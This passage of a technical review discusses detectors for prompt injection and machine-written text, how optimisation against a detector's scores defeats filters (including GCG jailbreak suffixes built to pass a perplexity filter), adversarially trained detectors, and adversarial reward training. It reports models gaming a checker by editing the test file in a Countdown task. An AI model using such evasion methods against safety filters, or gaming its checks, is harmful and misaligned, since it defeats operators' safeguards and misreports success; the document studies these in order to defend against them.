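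They did not try adding prompts from the public collections. Fomin's results with office emails make that look more promising, because his classifier's false positive rate was far lower when its training data included emails from the same source. The best natural sample would therefore probably come from the operator's own traffic. Somebody would have to remove the attacks first and update the sample as the users changed.

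New attack examples in the training data also need to be paired with similar legitimate texts. When Li and Liu added 435 attacks in formats such as JSON, code and log files, their detector caught more attacks, but its false positive rate on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%.

### Separate thresholds

An operator can also set a different threshold for each language or subject. This works if legitimate texts in one group score higher than those in another, but attacks in that group score higher still. It works badly for prompts like those in *PIDS-Bench*, where many legitimate texts score as high as attacks. A threshold high enough to accept them would let many attacks through.

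False positive rates are also hard to measure for rare groups. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 honest prompts with no false alarms. The operator of a chatbot may not have that many in a language few users speak, let alone for each subject in that language.

Shire and Kim point out that separate thresholds can also give attackers a way around the filter. If JSON prompts get a more lenient threshold, an attacker can put the attack in JSON. An attacker can choose the language just as easily. Thresholds based on something harder to fake, such as which of the operator's own applications sent the text, would be safer.

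### Human review and a second check

Human reviewers can often recognise an honest prompt that a classifier has misjudged. Two people independently judged whether 200 of Shire and Kim's supposedly harmless prompts were harmless, and they disagreed on only one. Recognising optimised text may be harder, at least when the attack is subtle. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people suspected a computer had altered about a fifth of genuine reviews.

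Time is the main limit on human review. The filter in the opening example raises 10,940 alarms per million prompts. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 182 hours, and most users would not wait for an answer. Human review is more realistic for appeals, account suspensions and samples used to measure how often the filter is wrong.

A second automated check can review every prompt that the first filter flags while the user waits. Suppose it rejects 90% of the attacks it receives and 1% of the honest prompts. Of the 950 attacks and 9,990 honest prompts that the first filter flagged, it would reject 855 and about 100, so about 90% of its rejections would be correct. Overall recall would fall from 95% to 85.5%.

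That calculation is optimistic because both checks may make the same mistakes. If the second check also rejected 30% of the wrongly flagged prompts, about 3,000 honest users would still be refused, and only 22% of rejections would be correct. Operators therefore need to measure the second check's error rate on prompts the first filter flagged, since its error rate on ordinary traffic could be much lower. A check that uses different evidence, such as whether the request is harmful, is less likely to repeat the first filter's mistakes.

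Language models used as judges can also reject legitimate text, and the rate depends on the prompt. Fomin tried four prompts asking Llama to identify malicious text. One caught 11% of planted instructions with a false positive rate of 1.4%, while another caught 93% with a rate of 18.9%. This more sensitive prompt flagged 91% of one set of harmless emails. In Li and Liu's test, GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds per prompt, while their small detector took about 15 milliseconds.

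Even so, sending flagged text to a second check is usually better than refusing it outright. As Shire and Kim note, a chatbot that misunderstands an honest request can sometimes recover when the user rephrases it, but a prompt blocked by the filter never reaches the chatbot. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's two-stage system shows that this arrangement can also save money. The first filter can have a fairly high false positive rate, provided the second check is accurate on the unusual texts it receives.

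## What happens when text is optimised against the detector itself?

A detector that misses only 2% of optimised texts in a test may miss most of them once a search can use its score. The test measures errors on texts that were optimised without regard to the detector. A search that uses the score tries many candidates and keeps the ones the detector accepts, so it collects the detector's errors even when they are rare. If each candidate had an independent 2% chance of passing, a search through 100 of them would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that passed (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

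Variants of one text tend to get similar scores, so a search may do worse than it would if the scores were independent. It may also do better, because each score helps it choose the next candidates. There are also many errors to find, because most possible strings are unlike the detector's training examples and get nearly arbitrary scores. TextFooler did much better with Wang and colleagues' detector inside its search than it probably would have against the same detector used as a filter.

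### Frozen, hidden and retrained detectors

A frozen detector keeps the same weights and threshold while text is optimised against it. Any error the optimiser finds therefore stays exploitable, and the optimiser can keep searching for as long as its owner funds the search.

If the optimiser can't see a detector's scores, it has to use a substitute detector, and the resulting text evades the hidden one only if the two share some errors. Few deployed detectors are completely hidden, since a user can usually tell whether a prompt was blocked.

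Retraining a detector on the texts that got past it may remove the errors that let them through. But somebody has to find and label those texts first, and between updates the detector is as fixed as one that is never retrained. A company can combine the two protections by hiding its detector and retraining it regularly.

### A perfect filter, until the attack changed

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tested defences with a deliberately trivial safety rule: a chat model must never output the word "purple". Any violation is unambiguous, so a failure cannot be blamed on a vague definition of harm. They fine-tuned three small chat models to avoid the word, then added prompt filters, including a perplexity filter modelled on Alon and Kamfonas's. The table shows how often the model with this filter avoided the word.

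| Model | Ordinary prompts | Existing GCG suffixes | Attacks that took the filter into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 100% | 100% | 24.2% |

The perplexity filter appeared to work perfectly on existing attacks, because every suffix raised the prompt's perplexity well above that of ordinary prompts. Once the attack was designed to evade the filter, almost all of the attacking prompts had lower perplexity than any ordinary prompt, so any threshold low enough to block them would also have blocked every ordinary prompt.

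The filter that Kim and colleagues tested scored the whole prompt, so their conclusion that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped this attack is too broad. A windowed score might have done better, as it did against Jain and colleagues' fluency-weighted attacks.

Kim and colleagues are right in general, though, that a defence has to hold against every attack, so its success rate against any one attack is only an upper bound on its strength. A defence that scores 100% against last year's attacks could still score 0% against the next one. They therefore assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence. They doubt that secrecy offers much protection, because attacks optimised against one model often work on others.

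They also tried retraining the chat models, rather than the filter, for a single round. The retrained models resisted every new suffix that GCG had found against the previous version. When GCG ran again on the retrained models, the models avoided the word at most 8.7% of the time. The second search on Llama-IT took nearly five times as many steps as the first, so retraining slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

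### A better score from simpler writing

The ELOQUENT lab, an academic competition on evaluating language models, asked its 2026 entrants to generate text that unseen detectors would classify as human. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Residuals of Humanity*, entered a small Llama model they trained by reinforcement learning, with a frozen stand-in detector supplying the reward. The stand-in was a smaller version of one of the best detectors from the previous year and had an F1 of 99% on its validation data.

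| Measure | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that passed the stand-in | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Words per text | 551 | 374 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Repetition of two-word sequences | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 41.9 | 52.7 |

The test used only 66 prompts, and the 98.5% pass rate depended partly on using the stand-in to choose among drafts. Without that selection, 59.1% passed. Either way, most texts passed a detector that had a nearly perfect test score.

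The trained model passed mainly by writing shorter, simpler and less varied text. The loss of variety is probably greater than it appears in the table, because shorter texts normally repeat fewer words, but these repeated more. The text was simpler even though its average sentence length rose from about 25 words to about 27. Repetition alone was not enough to pass, since another version of the model repeated itself more and passed less often.

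Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that evading a detector does not necessarily make writing more human. Scores on the detector's scale rose from 1.5% to 98.5%, but nothing else they measured improved by a comparable amount. This supports their conclusion but does not prove that the writing became less human, because they compared the trained models with the original model, not with people's answers to the same prompts, and did not ask readers to judge the texts.

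The hidden detectors in the official competition were harder to pass. The team's two entries came sixth and seventh. One had passed the stand-in detector 98.5% of the time and the other 80.3%, yet their official scores were almost the same (0.320 and 0.338, where lower was better). The higher pass rate apparently came mostly from errors specific to the stand-in.

### When hiding a detector helps

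Whether text that evades one detector also evades another depends on what the two measure. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained language models to score better on Fast-DetectGPT, then ran four detectors on the models' Reddit comments.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (the target) | Token probabilities | 0.65 | 0.35 |
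| Binoculars | Token probabilities | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| SemDetect | Meaning | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| StyleDetect | Writing style | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Binoculars failed as badly as the target detector, although the training had never used it, so keeping it secret would not have protected it. The two detectors that use other kinds of evidence hardly changed. StyleDetect had the advantage of 100 examples of the original models' writing for comparison, but SemDetect had the same examples and was much less accurate. Even training directly against StyleDetect lowered its AUROC only from 0.97 to 0.96.

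An AUROC of 0.35 is worse than chance, so the optimised comments scored as more human than people's own comments did. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.65, as good as before the attack. An operator who noticed could reverse the score or treat both extremes as suspicious, but the optimiser could then aim for the middle of the human range.

Detectors that rely on style can still be evaded. Rivera Soto and colleagues also developed a method that evaded every detector they tested, including StyleDetect, when the detectors had only one document to judge.

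### Training the detector with its attacker

If an optimiser will look for a detector's errors, the developer can look for them first. GREATER, a system for detecting machine-written text, does this by training an attacker and a detector together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, describe it. (Developers can also use such a pair to improve the generator, which is a different aim with its own difficulties.)

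The attacker makes small edits to machine-written texts so that the detector will classify them as human. It sees only the detector's verdicts, and it includes a small network that estimates which words matter most to them. It never edits human texts, on the reasoning that nobody needs to disguise those. The detector is a fine-tuned language model whose loss for a text x with correct label c and edited version x̃ is

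loss = −log P(c | x) − log P(c | x̃)

The detector has to classify both the original and edited versions of a text correctly. At each training step, the program first updates the attacker while the detector stays fixed, then updates the detector on the attacker's new edits. Unlike a fixed set of altered texts, these edits are easy to recognise at first and become harder as the attacker improves.

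Li and colleagues tested GREATER's detector on 11 ways of altering machine text, including paraphrasing, typos, inserted emoji and mixed languages, and on six attacks that search for errors. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded against it and against an ordinary fine-tuned detector.

| Attacks | Ordinary detector | GREATER's detector |
|---|---|---|
| 11 kinds of alteration | 33.8% | 1.8% |
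| Five published search attacks | 60.1% | 5.7% |
| GREATER's own attacker | 96.6% | 46.1% |
| All 17 | 45.2% | 5.5% |

The first two rows are impressive because the detector had not been trained on any of those attacks. Training on a fixed set of altered texts transferred much less well. A detector trained on edited texts let through 4.6% of edited texts but 54.7% of paraphrases, while one trained on paraphrases let through 6.3% of paraphrases but 32.3% of edited texts.

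The third row best indicates what would happen if somebody optimised against the finished detector. The attacker still succeeded nearly half the time, but it needed about three times as many queries as before. The overall average of 5.5% is much lower because 16 of the 17 attacks in it were weaker.

Success rates on altered machine text also say nothing about false alarms, so an operator would need the false positive rate as well.

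Training against even a weak attacker made the detector much more resistant to paraphrasing. With the weakest attacker that Li and colleagues tried, paraphrasing succeeded against the trained detector 10.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary detector. Training against the strongest attacker reduced this to 3.5%. The choice of the detector's underlying model mattered more than the attacker's strength. After the same training, paraphrasing succeeded 1.7% of the time against the largest model and 43.4% against one of the smallest.

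The method also needs enough data. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) trained detectors on very small sets of labelled texts. Under a strong rewriting attack, GREATER and the other earlier detectors they tested fell close to chance. Their own system, REACT, also updates an attacker and a detector in turn, and attacks on it succeeded 10.0% of the time, averaged over four attacks, four datasets and four training set sizes.

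REACT's training data include human texts that a language model has rewritten, and Duan and colleagues label these texts as machine-written. That is reasonable if the goal is to identify who produced the final wording. But it would teach a filter to reject writing that people have polished with a model, which an operator might not want.

### The limit set by overlap

Retraining can remove a detector's avoidable errors, but some errors are unavoidable. If an optimiser and a person could both have written a text, nobody can be sure of its source from the text alone. Total variation distance measures how often this problem arises. For machine text with distribution m and human text with distribution h, it is

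TV = ½ × Σ |m(x) − h(x)|

where the sum runs over every possible text x. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that 1 − TV is the overlap between the distributions. If both sources are equally common, even an ideal detector is wrong at least half as often as that, or ½(1 − TV) of the time.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this overlap into a limit on AUROC. At any threshold, recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, because no set of texts differs in probability between the two distributions by more than that. The best conceivable curve of recall against false positives therefore starts at TV, rises in a straight line and stays at 1 once it gets there. The area under it gives

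AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible error, equal classes | Highest possible recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 45% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% | 91% |

The last column matters most for a filter. At a TV of 0.5, a detector can still have a respectable AUROC, but a filter allowed one false alarm per 100 human texts can catch at most about half of the machine texts.

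The theorem applies to any two distributions, so it covers optimised and natural text. Whether it matters in practice depends on the TV between the two, which is extremely hard to estimate for anything as varied as language. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as language models improve. They found that it did for successively larger versions of GPT-2, but they measured it with the vocabulary reduced to five groups of tokens. Merging tokens can only hide differences, so the true distances were probably larger.

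There is also no single distribution h of human text. Schnell points out that schoolchildren, novelists and scientists writing in a second language write differently from one another. A general-purpose detector has to recognise every kind of human writing, while an optimiser only needs to get close to one plausible kind.

### More text from the same source

The limit above applies to one observation. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often has several, such as all the posts from one account. If the samples are independent and TV for a single sample is above zero, the distance between the two distributions of whole collections approaches 1 exponentially as the collection grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV means the detector needs about four times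 as many samples.

Suppose two sources differ only in a turn of phrase that appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones, so that TV is 0.2. A detector that judges a single text by this phrase is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 25 texts from the same source is right 85% of the time, and this rises to 98% with 101 texts. If the rates were 55% and 45%, for a TV of 0.1, it would take about 100 texts to reach 84%.

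In an experiment with GPT-2 text, Chakraborty and colleagues found that giving a simple classifier two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent sample would have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else may have contributed, such as the same passages appearing in several pairs.

Rivera Soto and colleagues provide more recent support. Their first set of optimised Reddit comments became detectable with five samples. Comments from their stronger method became detectable only beyond about 50 samples. Five samples were enough for blogs, which the method had not been trained on.

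Longer texts also help, though less reliably. Sentences in one document share a subject and an author, so 50 sentences contain less evidence than 50 independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a larger sample requirement for dependent text. Schnell notes that extra text cannot make an ideal detector worse, but without further assumptions it may not reduce the error to zero.

Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as two distributions move closer together, and Chakraborty and colleagues reply by describing how much evidence it takes to tell them apart while a gap remains, so both can be right. The reply is encouraging for a university with years of a student's essays, or a website with an account's full history. It is less useful for a chatbot filter, which may have only one prompt from a new account and has to decide before the model answers.

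### Texts that must also achieve something

If text were optimised only to look human, the optimiser could copy sentences from a library of human writing. The total variation distance (TV) between its output and human text would be close to zero, and no detector could do much better than chance. But optimised text usually has to achieve something else too, such as making a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, and copied sentences would rarely do that.

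The definition of TV shows why this matters. Let s be the share of an optimiser's texts that achieve its goal, and e the share of natural texts that happen to achieve it. TV is at least as large as the difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of texts, including the set that achieves the goal. So

TV ≥ s − e

If 90% of the optimised texts work and 0.1% of natural texts would, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.899, however natural the optimised texts look. The upper limit that Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem places on a detector's AUROC is then at least 0.995, so the theorem barely constrains the detector. The optimiser can reduce the distance below 0.899 only if fewer of its texts work.

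The protection disappears when the goal is easy. Plenty of natural text makes an acceptable essay or product review, so e is high and the inequality guarantees very little. This is one reason to be careful when applying pessimistic results about machine-written essays to adversarial suffixes. Handwritten jailbreaks complicate this, since a natural sample containing many of them would also have a higher e.

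A large distance only means that some detector could work, and that detector may be impractical. The obvious one would run each prompt through the model and check whether it achieved the attacker's goal. A filter that uses less computation may be unable to detect the difference. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, there are language models whose harmful prompts no filter can tell from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The paper acknowledges that the models in the proof are contrived, and the theorem does not show that any existing chatbot is like this.

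Checking the model's output avoids some of these difficulties, because the optimiser cannot remove the result it is trying to produce. In the Purple Problem, a program that searches each answer for the forbidden word enforces the rule perfectly. Most harms are harder to recognise than a word, and Ball and colleagues also proved that in some settings no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones.

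## Why is training a generator and a discriminator together unstable, and what makes it work?

GREATER trains an attacker and a detector against each other to get a better detector. Developers can use the same method to get a better text generator. The discriminator supplies the reward during training, and they discard it afterwards. A generator and discriminator trained this way are called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. GANs worked well for images in the 2010s and poorly for text, but a few recent projects have revived them to fix flaws that other rewards miss.

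### The game, step by step

In each round, the generator writes a batch of texts. The program mixes them with human texts and updates the discriminator to tell the two apart. The discriminator then scores the generator's texts, and the program updates the generator to make high-scoring texts more probable. The two sides push the same quantity in opposite directions:

V = average of log D(x) over human texts + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated texts

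The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it. If both were ideal, the generator would eventually write exactly like the human sample, and the discriminator would score every text 0.5.

A generator and a discriminator trained together rarely reach a stable balance. With text, the first difficulty is that the generator has to choose discrete tokens. An image generator outputs pixel values, which can change by tiny amounts, so the program can calculate how each of the generator's weights affects the discriminator's score. A text generator outputs probabilities and then draws a token. Raising the probability of "cat" from 0.30 to 0.31 usually leaves the drawn token, and therefore the score, unchanged, so the program can't calculate the effect of each weight in the same way.

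*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways around this. One replaces the draw with a smooth approximation, which introduces a systematic error. The other, REINFORCE, treats the discriminator's score as a reward R(x) and changes the weights in proportion to

(R(x) − b) × ∇ log p(x)

where p(x) is the generator's probability of writing x, ∇ is the derivative with respect to its weights and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Texts that score above the baseline become more probable, and texts below it become less so. This is right on average but very noisy, because one score for a 50-token sentence does not reveal which tokens earned it.

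### When the discriminator wins too early

Suppose the generator writes four drafts, and the baseline is their average score.

| Draft | Score from a balanced discriminator | Minus average | Score from an overconfident discriminator | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.0004 | +0.0002 |

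Both discriminators rank the drafts identically, but the overconfident one produces updates 2,000 times smaller. Scaling those updates back up would also scale up the noise. A discriminator this confident has probably found a giveaway that all four drafts share, so the tiny differences between their scores may have little to do with quality. A generator that starts from random weights writes gibberish, so the discriminator is normally this confident early in training.

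### Moving rewards, collapse and cycles

Every update to the discriminator changes the generator's reward. If short sentences scored well in one round, the generator will write more of them, and the discriminator may then learn to mark them down. The changing reward also makes progress hard to monitor. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) used an adversarial reward to teach models to reason. In some of their runs, the reward rose while accuracy on test questions did not. They warn that a discriminator accuracy near 50%, which in theory indicates success, is meaningful only if task accuracy is also rising.

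The reward for a text also doesn't depend directly on how often the generator writes it, so the generator can do best in the short run by repeating whatever currently scores highest. This is known as mode collapse. The discriminator can learn to penalise the repeated text for being too common, but the generator may then switch to another text. If the discriminator has stopped penalising the first text by then, the generator can return to it and the cycle can repeat.

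*ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) measured this forgetting on a generator that summarised news articles. A discriminator trained on the generator's current summaries gave them an average probability of 0.23 of being human-written. It gave 0.31 to summaries from the same generator one epoch (a full pass through the training data) earlier, and 0.79 to human summaries. The forgetting was mild, but it happened within a single epoch.

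In the same experiment, the discriminator had a more serious weakness with summaries generated at temperature 0. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, and at 0 the generator always picks the most likely one. The discriminator had trained on summaries sampled at the ordinary temperature of 1, and it gave the temperature-0 summaries an average score of 0.76, almost the same as human ones. Deployed summarisers usually produce text close to the temperature-0 kind, so the discriminator's scores were least reliable on the kind of summary used in practice.

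### Language GANs from 2017 to 2020

The early systems first trained the generator with maximum likelihood, the standard method, which raises the probability of each next token in human text. This kept the discriminator from immediately telling generated text from human text when adversarial training began. The adversarial training was short and often used small updates. The systems' developers reported better samples than maximum likelihood alone produced.

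*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that these comparisons had ignored diversity. One popular benchmark takes its training text from a fixed model, so researchers can calculate how improbable each generated text is under that model. Four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, where lower is better, and a plain likelihood model scored 9.40. Lowering the likelihood model's temperature to 0.4, with no further training, improved its score to 5.50. At a temperature of 0.001 it scored 4.58, because the benchmark could not detect that it would have been writing almost the same text every time.

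Caccia and colleagues ran each system at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. The likelihood model tied with one GAN variant on the synthetic text and beat every other system there. It also beat all the GANs on real news. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the GANs' weaker results, since they tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and only 50 of the likelihood model.

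De Masson d'Autume and colleagues dropped likelihood pre-training. Their discriminator scored a sentence after every word, so the generator was rewarded for a good opening even if the rest of the sentence was bad. The reward was 2D − 1, where D is the discriminator's score, so it stayed between −1 and 1. Very large batches helped most, by averaging out the noise in REINFORCE's gradient estimates. They also regularised the discriminator to keep it from memorising its training text. None of 50 runs with different random seeds collapsed.

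The resulting model did slightly better than maximum likelihood on overall similarity to real text but was worse at local grammar. Its perplexity on news was 154, compared with 42 for the likelihood model, although perplexity favours likelihood training. Using five discriminator updates per generator update did not work, and neither did switching from a simple discriminator to a complex one partway through training. Training against past versions of the two networks made no difference.

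Scialom and colleagues went back to a pretrained generator but sampled its training texts mostly at low temperatures, so that both networks concentrated on likely wording. They also replaced 1% of the discriminator's training examples with older ones. They tested the generator on writing questions about a passage, using BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with a human-written question.

| Training method | BLEU-4 |
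|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.65 |
| Followed by an ordinary GAN | 18.84 |
| Followed by ColdGAN | 20.55 |
| Followed by ColdGAN, without the older examples | 20.52 |

The older examples were included to counter forgetting, but they contributed almost nothing here. Cautious sampling turned a small loss into a small gain. After several years of work, language GANs were slightly ahead of a much simpler method on a few tasks.

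### VARL: a discriminator with less to do

Damani and colleagues give the discriminator a smaller job. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), starts from a language model that already writes fluently and uses a program to check whether each output is correct. The discriminator only has to supply what the checker misses. For a prompt x and an output y, the reward is

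R = C(y) × D(φ(y), x)

where C(y) is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails, D is the discriminator's probability that a human wrote it, and φ(y) is the part or summary of the output that the discriminator receives.

Multiplying the checker's score by the discriminator's score, D, penalises cheating more than adding them would. Suppose two outputs each score 1 from the checker, but one is correct and has a D of 0.5, while the other exploits a flaw in the checker and has a D of 0.01. Addition would give them rewards of 1.5 and 1.01, so the exploit would earn about two thirds as much as the correct output. Multiplication gives them 0.5 and 0.01. Damani and colleagues found that this choice mattered little for fixing bugs but a great deal on a task with a checker that was easy to exploit.

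They also considered transforming D before multiplying. The table shows what a correct output would earn under each of the four options they compared.

| Reward for a correct output | D = 0.2 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | −1.39 | 0 | 9.21 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 9.21 |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.99 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.9999 |

With the log odds in the top row, a correct answer that looks machine-written earns −1.39 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly. The next two options are always positive but have no upper limit, so a few extreme scores could dominate an update. Plain D is always positive and never exceeds 1.

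It also has a neat interpretation. The expected reward is the share of outputs that pass, multiplied by the average D among those that do. If the discriminator is ideal, that average equals

½ − ¼ × Σ (h(z) − m(z))² / (h(z) + m(z))

where h and m are the human and model probabilities of each possible feature description z. The sum, called the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, is 0 when the distributions match and 2 when they do not overlap. A model that always passes and writes exactly like people earns 0.5 on average. Damani and colleagues say that multiplication makes correctness the primary objective. That is true in the sense that a wrong answer earns nothing, but a model could still gain by giving up a little accuracy for a larger proportional improvement in D.

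### What the discriminator compares

The feature map φ determines which differences can affect the reward. For bug fixes, φ removes the model's reasoning and leaves the code. For stories, another language model writes a short description of the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the discriminator receives only that description.

When Damani and colleagues used the full stories instead, the discriminator relied heavily on length. The generator's stories swung between longer and shorter during training, and the reward from the story judge was lower. This is the moving-reward problem in a modern system, and removing length as a cue helped.

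VARL stabilises training in several other ways. The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before the generator's first update. It trains only on outputs that passed the check, since its score has no effect on those that failed, and wrong answers would be too easy to spot. Half of its machine-written examples are recent, and the other half are a random sample from the whole run so far. It also stops updating whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reaches 80%, which keeps it from becoming too good at telling the generator's text from natural text.

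### What VARL achieved

Damani and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks. The first was bug fixing, with 22,000 training examples from programming competitions. The second was story writing, where an output passed the check if a language model preferred it to a human story written for the same prompt. A different, stronger model judged the final results. The third was Countdown, where the model had to combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54 (54/2 + 29). It also had to return the test file unchanged, but it could pass the test by editing that file.

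| Task and measure | Before | VARL | Checker only | Discriminator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, programs that pass | 50% | 65% | Similar accuracy, far larger edits | Small edits, no gain in accuracy |
| Stories, wins against human stories | 2% | 22% | Slightly more wins, much less variety | Small gain |
| Countdown, problems really solved | 20% | 60% | Cheating on more than 96% | Little cheating, little gain |

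Training with the discriminator's reward alone did not improve accuracy, as it should have if the discriminator had learned to recognise correct code. The discriminator evidently learned what human edits look like, which is much easier to see in examples than whether the code works. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the human answers directly, had the same weakness on bug fixes. On stories it even lowered the win rate, because the model's writing became incoherent and repetitive.

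The discriminator prevented problems seen in the checker-only model's stories. More than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were closer to human ones on these measures, but the comparison slightly favours VARL because the discriminator's descriptions included tone and style. The win rate of 22% is also far below the 50% that would mean parity, and language models did all the judging.

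On Countdown, VARL nearly matched a model trained with a checker that could not be cheated. Cheating appeared around step 30, then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work. They do not claim this will always happen, and they say careful engineering reduced but did not eliminate the instability of adversarial training.

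### Different ways to keep the pair balanced

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with a model that plays chords to accompany a live melody. Rewarding the model for harmony made it repeat a few safe chords. One musician complained that an earlier system trained this way "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Wu, Brade and colleagues added a discriminator that receives only the chords and compares them with those in real songs.

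Fanconi and colleagues studied mathematical, medical and scientific questions. They had worked solutions to imitate but no separate checker. The table compares how the three projects kept training stable.

| | VARL | Music | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 20 steps of discriminator training alone | 200 steps with one discriminator update per five generator updates | 250 steps of discriminator training alone |
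| Discriminator updates after that | Only while its accuracy is below 80% | Only while the generator's recent realism reward averages above 1.0 | Three per generator update |
| Older examples | Half, drawn from the whole run | None | The 50 most recent batches |
| Limit on the reward | Between 0 and 1 | No upper limit | Extreme values clipped |

The music reward is −log(1 − D), one of the options that Damani and colleagues rejected because it has no upper limit. It still worked, perhaps because Wu and colleagues trained the discriminator on softened labels, which discourages extreme scores. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the discriminator stayed frozen until it rated the generator's chords as more likely real than not, and it received only 67 updates in 1,000 rounds.

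The reasoning project did the opposite and gave the discriminator extra updates, probably because its discriminator had a harder task. Fanconi and colleagues worried that a discriminator trained to separate expert solutions from the model's would just learn the experts' style. So they labelled the model's solutions as good when they reached the expert's answer, and added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples. Both classes then contained model-written text, so the discriminator couldn't separate them by recognising the author.

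This relabelling helped more than most of the stabilisers. On school mathematics problems, a small model reached 31% accuracy without it and 56% with it. Clipping the reward made no consistent difference. But comparing answers with an expert's is nearly the same as having a checker, and the resulting discriminator measures correctness more than naturalness.

The projects' results also differ from the earlier work on how often to give rewards. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues needed a score for every word. In the reasoning project, one score per solution was usually best, and scoring every token cut one model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 85.8% to 38.4%. A generator that starts from random weights needs rewards for small improvements, while one that already writes complete solutions is probably harmed more by errors in thousands of separate scores.

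Few of these stabilisers have good evidence of their own. Damani and colleagues report no separate tests of the warm-up, the replay of older examples or the 80% limit, so any of them could be unnecessary.

### A discriminator compared with a KL penalty

The usual way to keep a model's writing natural during reinforcement learning is a fixed rule. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

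β × KL, where KL = average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the model's outputs

π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the current model and the reference give to an output y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The rule needs no human examples during this stage of training, and because the reference never changes, the rule doesn't make the generator's objective shift as training proceeds.

The penalty failed to prevent cheating on Countdown. Damani and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the model cheated more than 96% of the time with each, compared with 1% with VARL. They attribute this to the penalty working token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole output.

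Some arithmetic suggests a more basic reason. Suppose the reference solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and cheats 10% of the time. In the demonstrations, 10% of the solutions cheat, and we assume the rest are honest and correct. The table compares a model that always solves the problem with one that always cheats, assuming their outputs otherwise look like those of the reference and the demonstrations.

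| Model | KL | Penalty at β = 0.01 | Ideal discriminator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves it honestly | log(1/0.2) = 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.9/(0.9 + 1) = 0.47 |
| Always cheats | log(1/0.1) = 2.3 | 0.023 | 0.1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.09 |

The KL penalty depends only on how rare a behaviour was under the reference model, and honest success was nearly as rare as cheating, so a larger β would discourage both. The discriminator separates them because honest solutions are common in the demonstrations.

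By the same formula, if 10% of the demonstrations contain cheating but only 1% of the model's outputs do, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating output a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91. Training against it would therefore raise the cheating rate until it was back near 10%. The measured rate was much lower, perhaps because the model's way of cheating looked different from the one in the demonstrations. Removing the cheating demonstrations is safer than relying on such a difference.

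A stronger KL penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human writing but reduced wins. Even with the strongest penalty tested, the stories were further from human ones than VARL's were. The music results are consistent with this. The table shows a diversity score and the share of melody notes that fit the chord, both measured on held-out songs.

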